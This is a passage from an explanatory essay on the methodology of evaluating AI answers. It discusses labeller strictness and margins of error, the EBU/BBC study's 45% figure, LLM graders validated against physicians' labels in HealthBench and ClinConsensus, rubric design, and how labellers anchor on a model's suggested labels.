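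This advice doesn't transfer directly to evaluations of AI answers. The simulated models predicted how people would label a fixed comment or conversation, whereas in an answer evaluation people label what the model wrote. The case for more questions is strong when the result is the share of answers that are correct, but researchers need more people per answer if they want to know how many users would find each one acceptable.

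*Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) provides evidence for spreading labels over more items even when opinions matter. The task was to predict how a whole panel would label an item from only some of its votes. On three collections of conversations labelled for emotion, a second extra label on the same item improved predictions much less than the first. In all 15 tests, spreading a fixed number of labels over more items did better than concentrating them on fewer, and significantly better in 14. The paper does not claim that this holds beyond those collections.

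The trade-off also arises within a single answer. In the TREC 2024 evaluation of AI answers with citations, systems could cite up to 20 passages for each sentence. The organisers did not have the resources to check them all, so labellers judged only the first passage cited for each sentence, according to *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025). This let the organisers cover more topics. But if the first passage didn't support a sentence and the second did, the sentence would still count as unsupported.

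### Margins of error that include the labellers

Published margins of error often account only for the choice of questions. They estimate how much the score would change if the same labellers judged answers to different questions, but readers usually also want to know how much it would change with different labellers.

Suppose three labellers each judge the same 1,000 answers and the average pass rate is 88.5%. The usual margin of error for 1,000 answers is ±2 points. If the three vary in strictness as much as the HealthBench physicians did (a standard deviation of about 6.6 points), the margin grows to about ±8, and adding more questions would hardly reduce it. Dividing the work among 30 labellers would cut it to about ±3, even with one label per answer.

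Researchers can estimate such a margin by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly resampling the data they already have. They draw questions at random, allowing repeats, then draw labellers in the same way and recalculate the score. After perhaps 1,000 repetitions, the range that contains the middle 95% of the scores is the confidence interval. Each labeller is drawn with all of their labels, because drawing labels separately for every question would scatter a strict person's labels and make the strictness look like random noise.

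Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, measured the effect of this choice. One of their datasets has 350 chatbot conversations, each rated for safety by the same 123 people. With 5,000 labels, the p-value for a difference in accuracy between two simulated models was 0.019 when they ignored who had given each label and 0.045 when they took this into account. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least that large if the models were equally accurate.

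The effect was larger for social media comments that people had labelled in batches of 20. Detecting the difference in accuracy at the usual significance threshold of 0.05 seemed to take 500 labels when the analysis ignored the batches, but took 2,500 when it accounted for them. This analysis requires a record of which labeller gave each label, which many published datasets don't include.

Labellers' strictness affects a comparison between systems less if the same people judge every system, because a strict person marks them all down. If different people judge each system, the gap between the systems' scores also includes any difference in strictness between the groups of labellers.

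### Questions that drop out

Some labels may also be missing, and the reported accuracy then covers only the labelled answers. Suppose labellers skip 20 of 120 answers and pass 82 of the other 100. The reported accuracy is 82%. Across all 120 answers, it would have been 85% if all the skipped answers were good and 68% if they were all bad. Researchers who report these two limits don't have to guess why the labels are missing.

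The limits are far apart because a sixth of the answers have no label. The true figure is probably near 82% if labels are missing by accident, for example because a labeller was ill. It is probably lower if people skipped answers they found hard to check, as may have happened with GopherCite.

Leaving out disputed answers is another way to raise a score. In the example with three labellers, 20 of the 100 answers had split votes. Without them, 70 of 80 answers pass, which gives an accuracy of 87.5%, compared with 82% by majority vote. Reporting the clear cases separately is useful, but presenting 87.5% as the system's accuracy would hide that the hardest fifth of the answers are missing.

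### How journalists arrived at 45%

In October 2025, the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, published a BBC-led study of AI answers about the news. The headline of the press release, EBU's *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), put the rate of misrepresentation at 45%. The full report, EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), gives enough detail to see how that figure depends on the counting rules.

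The study used 30 questions based on real searches, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?" Twenty-two broadcasters from 18 countries put them to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. Those versions are now out of date. The broadcasters' 271 journalists judged 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written them.

The journalists rated each answer on five criteria:

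- Accuracy, with a separate question about direct quotations.
- Sourcing, or whether the sources shown supported the claims.
- Whether the answer separated opinion from fact.
- Editorialisation, or whether it added a point of view that readers might attribute to the broadcaster.
- Context, or whether a non-expert would have enough information to understand the answer.

For each criterion, they could report no issues, some issues, significant issues or "don't know". An inaccuracy was significant if it could materially mislead the reader, and minor inaccuracies that would not do so counted as "some issues". The 45% is the share of answers with a significant issue on at least one criterion. The same labels also give these figures:

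| What counts as a problem | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Any issue on any criterion | 81% |
| Any factual inaccuracy | 48% |
| A significant issue on any criterion | 45% |
| A significant issue with sourcing | 31% |
| A significant inaccuracy, including in quotations | 20% |
| A significant inaccuracy, not counting the separate question on quotations | 17% |

The second and last figures come from adding up the published counts for the general question about accuracy. Of the 2,709 answers, 464 had significant inaccuracies, 840 had minor ones and 1,364 had none, and the journalists were unsure about the other 41. One could therefore report either that half of the answers were completely accurate or that about four in five had no significant inaccuracy.

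Of all answers, 45% had a significant issue, but more than half of these (25% of all answers) had no significant inaccuracy. The press release's wording, that assistants "misrepresent news content 45% of the time", suggests that all of them got the news wrong. An accurate answer with no link to a source, for example, counted as having a significant sourcing issue. Leaving out the link is a real fault in a news service, because readers can't check the claim, but it is different from misreporting an event.

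Gemini accounts for much of the total. It had significant issues in 76% of its answers, mostly with sourcing, compared with 30% to 37% for the other three assistants. Without Gemini, the overall figure would be about 34%. The journalists began each question with a request to use their own organisation's sources where possible, which may have contributed. Gemini often named that organisation as a source without linking to it, and EBU and BBC acknowledge that this may have been a response to the request. Ordinary users probably don't often make that request, so Gemini's rate could be different for them.

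The rate also varied widely between broadcasters, from 26% to 67% for significant issues of any kind and from 8% to 40% for accuracy. Each set of labels covered only about 120 answers, but the resulting margin of error, about ±9 points, is too small to explain the whole range. The assistants may have been worse in some languages, or some newsrooms may have been stricter. Each organisation judged only its own answers, so the data can't separate these explanations. Two organisations that share a language could judge some of each other's answers to help separate them.

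This variation makes the overall figure less certain than it would be if the 2,709 answers were independent. Assuming independence gives a margin of ±2 points. If the broadcasters' rates have a standard deviation of about 10 points, which would fit the published range, the margin is about ±4. Neither margin includes the uncertainty from the choice of 30 questions. Refusals, technical problems or absent journalists left 51 of the planned 2,760 answers missing, but counting all of them as good or all as bad would change the 45% by about one point at most.

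The labellers were well qualified to spot errors in news, but they worked for organisations with an interest in the result. The broadcasters want more control over how AI companies use their work, and the EBU is pressing regulators to enforce existing laws. Hiding the assistants' names prevented favouritism between them, but labellers could still be too strict with all four. Project teams checked whether each significant issue was clearly evidenced and correctly classified. This would catch good answers that a journalist had wrongly marked down, but it would be less likely to find errors that a journalist had missed, so the corrected figure could also be too low.

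The BBC had done a similar study on its own a few months earlier, and the share of its answers with significant issues fell from 51% of 362 in the first round to 37% of 237 in the second. Chance alone is unlikely to explain that fall, though it could explain the smaller fall in significant inaccuracies, from 31% to 25%. The rounds also differed in that the first used paid versions of some assistants, and the second probably had fewer questions about fast-moving stories, which are difficult for assistants.

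Results also vary with the day the questions are asked. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks and had people label the answers. In *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the project's first report, the chatbots answered many questions reliably but sometimes gave outdated information, and in a few cases clearly contradicted their earlier answers. If a chatbot answers a question correctly on six days out of ten, a study that asks it once will record either a pass or a fail and can't measure the 60% rate, even with perfect labelling.

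## Human labels as the standard for automated graders

In the EBU study, 271 journalists judged 2,709 answers. A year later, *Does the Citation Matter?*, by Agnoli, Barna and two colleagues (2026), used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to grade 3,474 answers on 41,180 criteria. The result still depends on people, because physicians wrote the criteria, and the case for trusting GPT-4.1 relies on labels that physicians had given to other answers.

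### What a grader takes over from people

Many current accuracy figures come from language models that have been checked against human labels. People label a small set of answers, and researchers measure how often the model gives the same labels. If the agreement is high enough, the model grades the remaining answers alone.

The grader inherits the human criteria, including their flaws. If the guidelines accept half an answer as correct, the grader will do the same across thousands of answers. It also inherits the tie rule, which in the evaluation with the Tor question counted a comparison as a tie when three labellers gave three different verdicts. A grader that picked a winner there would be marked wrong, even though one of the labellers had picked the same winner.

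Graders chosen for their agreement with human labels can also miss the errors that labellers miss. If 20 of 100 answers contain an error and labellers notice only 10 of them, a grader that catches all 20 agrees with the labellers on 90 answers, while one that misses the same 10 errors as the labellers agrees on all 100. Researchers who choose by agreement will therefore choose the worse grader.

Replacing people with an automated grader removes some checks. A person can flag a question that makes no sense, or notice that an item asks about convictions when the ruling discusses sentences. A grader that can reply only "met" or "not met" can't report either problem. In *ClinConsensus*, a grader reply that the software can't read counts as "not met". Disagreement between two labellers also shows that an answer is hard to judge, which a single grader's verdict doesn't show. People may also revise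 their idea of a good answer as they read more of them (criteria drift), while the grader keeps applying the old criteria to new systems.

### Rubrics for a single question

Graders need specific instructions, so evaluators often write a separate rubric for each question. *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (2026) contrasts the general criterion "include all relevant clinical facts" with one that requires the dose of acetaminophen (paracetamol) for a user who weighs 50 kg. Applying the general criterion takes medical knowledge, but almost anyone can check whether an answer gives a dose for that weight.

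HealthBench's physicians weighted each criterion with points or penalties. In *ClinConsensus*, physicians gave every case exactly 30 criteria, because in a pilot shorter lists missed important content and longer ones gave too much space to details. All 30 count equally, so leaving out a safety warning lowers the score by the same amount as leaving out a minor detail.

In *MedRealMM* (Zhou, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a language model saved experts some time by drafting each rubric from a real doctor's reply to a patient. Physicians then asked for changes until they approved it. Points ranged from −20 to +20. Some AI models met at least as many positive criteria as the doctors but incurred more penalties, so the size of the penalties affects who scores higher. Suppose a rubric has five positive criteria worth 5 points each and a penalty for one dangerous error. A model meets all five criteria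 but makes the error, while a doctor meets three and avoids it. If the penalty is 5 points, the model scores 80% and the doctor 60%, but if it is 15 points, the model's score falls to 40%.

When the rubric is detailed, the choice of grader has little effect on scores. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), language models graded answers to 24 open exam questions. The answer explained 95.6% of the variance in scores, and the choice of grader explained only 0.2%. Without the official answer, the graders' reliability fell from 0.888 to 0.628 and scores rose.

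Whoever writes the rubric now makes the subjective choice. In *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026), one model wrote three rubrics for each programming task, and a grader scored the same code with all three. Scores varied about four times as much between rubrics as between repeated gradings with the same rubric, although the rubrics were almost the same length. Checking only whether a grader repeats its own scores would miss most of this variation.

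Rubrics that models write without expert revision can also mislead people. In *RubricBench* (2026), two people judged 100 comparisons and picked the right answer 92% of the time with human-written rubrics but 61% of the time with rubrics from Google's Gemini. Guessing would give about 50%. A model's rubric can also resemble an expert's and still reward different things. *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* reports that one model's rubrics overlapped moderately with experts' rubrics, and the two sets gave correlated scores. But when the researchers changed answers to satisfy the model's rubrics, their scores on the experts' rubrics did not improve.

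### Google's AI Overviews on health questions

Google shows AI Overviews, which are answers written by its Gemini model, at the top of search results. In September 2026, Agnoli and colleagues sent Google 3,611 health questions from HealthBench, and GPT-4.1 graded the overviews using HealthBench's rubrics. The overviews earned 38.2% of the available points overall, 54.2% for accuracy and 21.6% for completeness. Missing content accounted for 89% of the lost accuracy points, and false or harmful statements accounted for the rest.

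The researchers had no clinical training, so they relied on HealthBench's check of GPT-4.1 as a grader and repeated it on 3,000 cases that physicians had labelled. They used macro-F1, which is 1 for a perfect match and gives "met" and "not met" equal weight, so a grader can't do well by repeating the more common label. GPT-4.1 scored 0.707 against the physicians, who scored 0.681 against one another.

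This check covered only HealthBench's 34 shared criteria. Of the 41,180 criteria in the overview study, 35,028 (85%) each applied to only one conversation. GPT-4.1 may be better at grading these because they are more concrete, or worse because they involve more medical detail. How well it grades them matters a great deal to the result, because overviews met 91% of the shared criteria for accuracy and completeness but only 43% of the specific ones. The check also relied on physicians' labels of chatbot answers, not overviews.

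Macro-F1 also doesn't show whether a grader is too strict or too lenient. If physicians would mark 50 of 100 criteria as met, a grader that wrongly accepts 10 and wrongly rejects 10 has a macro-F1 of 0.80 and gives a pass rate of 50%. A grader that wrongly rejects 20 and makes no other mistakes has almost the same macro-F1, 0.79, but gives a pass rate of 30%.

The study's other automated grader, a small open model called HallOumi, had such a bias. It assessed whether the cited pages supported each statement in an overview. Two of the team's coders checked 100 statements between them and disagreed with HallOumi on 19. In 16 of those, the coder marked the statement as supported and HallOumi did not. Agnoli and colleagues therefore applied the standard correction for labelling mistakes, which raised the share of supported statements from 47.1% to 56.7% (95% confidence interval 45.3% to 68.6%).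 They couldn't check the rubric grades in this way without clinical expertise.

The wording of a criterion also affected what GPT-4.1 found. Where the rubric asked whether an overview was free of factual errors, 93.4% passed. But 2,065 rubrics named a particular false or harmful claim to avoid, such as advice to test blood levels every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days. In those cases, 22.2% of overviews made at least one such claim, and among those that had passed the general check, 28% did. GPT-4.1 may miss errors that the rubric doesn't describe, though some of the named claims may be unwise rather than false.

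### Agreeing as well as people do

The usual defence of an automated grader is that it agrees with people about as well as they agree with each other. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark for undesirable AI behaviour, uses this argument. Its grader agreed with six labellers with a kappa of 0.71, within 0.05 of the labellers' agreement with one another. The figure for agreement between labellers comes from only 90 responses, so its margin of error is about ±0.15.

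*Judge's Verdict* (2025) counts a grader as "human-like" if its average kappa is within one standard deviation of the human average. This test is easier to pass when people's agreement figures vary more, although that variation isn't a good reason to trust a grader.

A grader can also agree with people more often than they agree with each other just by predicting the most common label. If 80% of physicians would label each criterion "met", two physicians picked at random agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), while a grader that always gives the majority's label agrees with a random physician 80% of the time. That grader may be no more correct than the physicians, because the majority could be wrong. GPT-4.1's small lead over the physicians is therefore not evidence that it grades better than a physician.

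Many studies also make an unequal comparison, measuring the grader's agreement with an average or majority label but people's agreement with other individuals. He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, reanalysed three studies of software tasks to see how much this matters. In one, nine students rated the readability of code. The grader's agreement with their median rating was 0.28, apparently better than the students' agreement with one another, 0.23. But individual quirks partly cancel out in a median, and when the researchers compared each student with the median of the other eight, agreement was 0.40.

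Across all items, the best graders from the original studies scored below this fairer human figure in all nine comparisons, though the readability gap could be due to chance. Newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, were not consistently better. The HealthBench comparison avoids this particular problem because it scores GPT-4.1 against individual physicians' labels.

Automated graders sometimes seem to do best on the items that people dispute, but choosing items because people disagreed guarantees low agreement among those people. On summaries of code where all three raters gave different scores for content, GPT-4-turbo's agreement with the median was above 0.4, while the raters' agreement with each other was close to zero. To test the effect of this selection, He and colleagues put one of the human raters in the grader's place and selected the summaries on which the other two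 disagreed. That rater appeared to have a similar lead.

A grader's measured agreement with humans also depends on which humans provided the ratings. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* tests a grader on the summaries that experts and crowd workers had rated so differently. Depending on the criterion, the grader's correlation was 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts and 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowd workers. A grader 64 times the size of the smallest one tested correlated much more strongly with the experts, but its correlation with the crowd workers stayed close to zero. Checking the crowd workers' reliability would not have revealed the problem, because they agreed with one another. Their ratings depended partly on which news article a summary covered but hardly at all on which system had written it, so they were useless for comparing systems.

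### One grader and two groups of physicians

*ClinConsensus* tests GPT-5.1 as a grader against two separate groups of physicians. The first had 90 physicians, mostly residents, and the second had 45, mostly more senior. Each group labelled the same answers from 11 AI models, making 82,500 decisions. GPT-5.1's macro-F1 was 0.779 against the first group and 0.738 against the second. Agreement between the two groups averaged 0.772 and ranged from 0.706 to 0.837 depending on which model had written the answers.

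GPT-5.1 marked 36.9% of criteria as met, while the two groups of physicians marked 51.0% and 54.3%. A score based on its grades would be 14 to 17 points lower than one based on the physicians' labels, even though by the usual argument it is roughly as good a grader as a physician. GPT-5.1 was stricter than both groups, so one lenient group can't explain the gap.

The grader's strictness matters more for the benchmark's main score, which is zero for any answer that meets fewer than 10 of its 30 criteria. The researchers chose 10 because answers written by physicians met 10.2 criteria on average when other physicians judged them. GPT-5.1 credits answers with about 72% as many criteria as the first group did, so an answer that physicians would credit with 13 criteria might be credited with only 9 and score zero. The researchers preferred this strict grader partly because it gives conservative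 results. The choice of grader affected rankings less. Four of the top five systems stayed in the top five when the researchers instead used a model trained on physicians' labels.

The physicians' own answers met only 34% of the criteria, so the 38.2% for AI Overviews is hard to interpret without knowing what a physician would score on the same questions. AI Overviews may also score lower because they are short, since physicians wrote HealthBench's rubrics for somewhat longer answers.

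### Correcting a model's labels

Having people check a model's labels may be a quick way to get human labels. The TREC 2024 evaluation of answers with citations provides some evidence of how this affects the labels. Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025) report in *Assessing Support for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* that labellers worked from scratch on 22 topics, deciding whether a cited passage gave a sentence full, partial or no support. For another 14 topics, they first saw the label that GPT-4o had chosen. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* says they were to read the text carefully and use that label "as a reference".

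Labellers gave exactly the same label as GPT-4o 56% of the time from scratch and 72% of the time when they had seen it. The published counts show where the difference arose:

| GPT-4o's label | Same label from scratch | Same label after seeing GPT-4o's |
|---|---|---|
| Full support | 66% | 76% |
| Partial support | 33% | 59% |
| No support | 76% | 84% |

The topics differed, so this was not a controlled experiment. GPT-4o gave slightly fewer "partial" labels on the second set, but this would have raised agreement by only about one point. The biggest change was in the middle category, where the right label is least clear and a suggestion might have the most influence.

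Higher agreement could mean that labellers anchored on GPT-4o's label, or that the label helped them notice something they would have missed. To separate these explanations, researchers could show some labellers deliberately wrong labels. Anchored labellers would often accept these labels instead of rejecting them as careful readers would.

Thakur and colleagues found that labellers working from scratch had overlooked supporting text. An independent person re-judged 537 of the disagreements between GPT-4o and the labellers, drawn from both sets of topics, and matched GPT-4o about half the time and the original labeller about a third of the time. This suggests that some of GPT-4o's apparent errors were really the labellers'. However, the independent judge chose "full support" for half of these items, so a more lenient standard could also explain the result. The sample also excluded errors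 that GPT-4o and the labeller shared.

GPT-4o tended to grade more leniently than the human labellers. If full support counts as 1 and partial support as a half, the average score for the topics judged from scratch is 53% with the human labels and 64% with GPT-4o's. The human and GPT-4o rankings of the 45 submissions were still similar, with a Kendall's tau of 0.88 to 0.89.

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) gives stronger evidence of anchoring, because people judged the same material with and without suggestions. In this preregistered experiment, 410 labellers assigned themes to quotes from community discussions. Those who saw a model's suggestions often adopted them and mostly felt more confident, but worked no faster. When the researchers used these labels to evaluate the model, its measured performance rose significantly, although the model's labels had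 not changed. Choosing themes is more subjective than checking a citation, so the effect on support labels may be smaller, but human labels that began as a model's suggestions are still a poor standard for testing that model.

### Searchers as the standard at Bing

Microsoft began using language models to label Bing search results in late 2022 and chose its grader by a different human standard, described in *Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences* (Thomas, Spielman and colleagues, 2024). People who had searched for something they needed marked the results as good, neutral or bad. By 2023 these labels had produced about 2.5 million pairs of results in which the searcher preferred one to the other. Microsoft chose the model and instructions that best predicted those preferences.

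Measured against the searchers' own labels, GPT-4 was 28% more accurate than typical crowd workers, at a twentieth of the cost. Microsoft's own employees were 24% more accurate than typical crowd workers, and the best-trained crowd workers were 19% more accurate. If the employees' labels had been the standard, every disagreement with them would have counted as GPT-4's mistake, even when GPT-4 was right about what the searcher wanted.

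Small changes in the wording of GPT-4's instructions had large effects on its agreement with human labellers. In a separate test, Thomas and colleagues wrote 42 versions of the same instructions and compared GPT-4's labels for 3,000 documents with those of TREC labellers, who had also written the queries. Kappa ranged from 0.50 to 0.72, and nothing in the wording showed which version would do better. An agreement figure therefore applies only to a model with particular instructions, and researchers who reword the instructions need to measure agreement again.

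Microsoft also had trained labellers recheck a sample of the model's recent labels each week, and specialists investigated any change in the pattern of disagreement. Large changes were rare, and the specialists sided with the model as often as with the labellers.

The searchers judged web pages rather than AI answers. Like Arena's voters, they may not know whether what they read is correct, and Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that distracting captions or unreliable results can sway them. The searchers' queries also came with descriptions of what they needed, and the researchers expect the model's labels to be less accurate for ordinary queries, which have no such descriptions.
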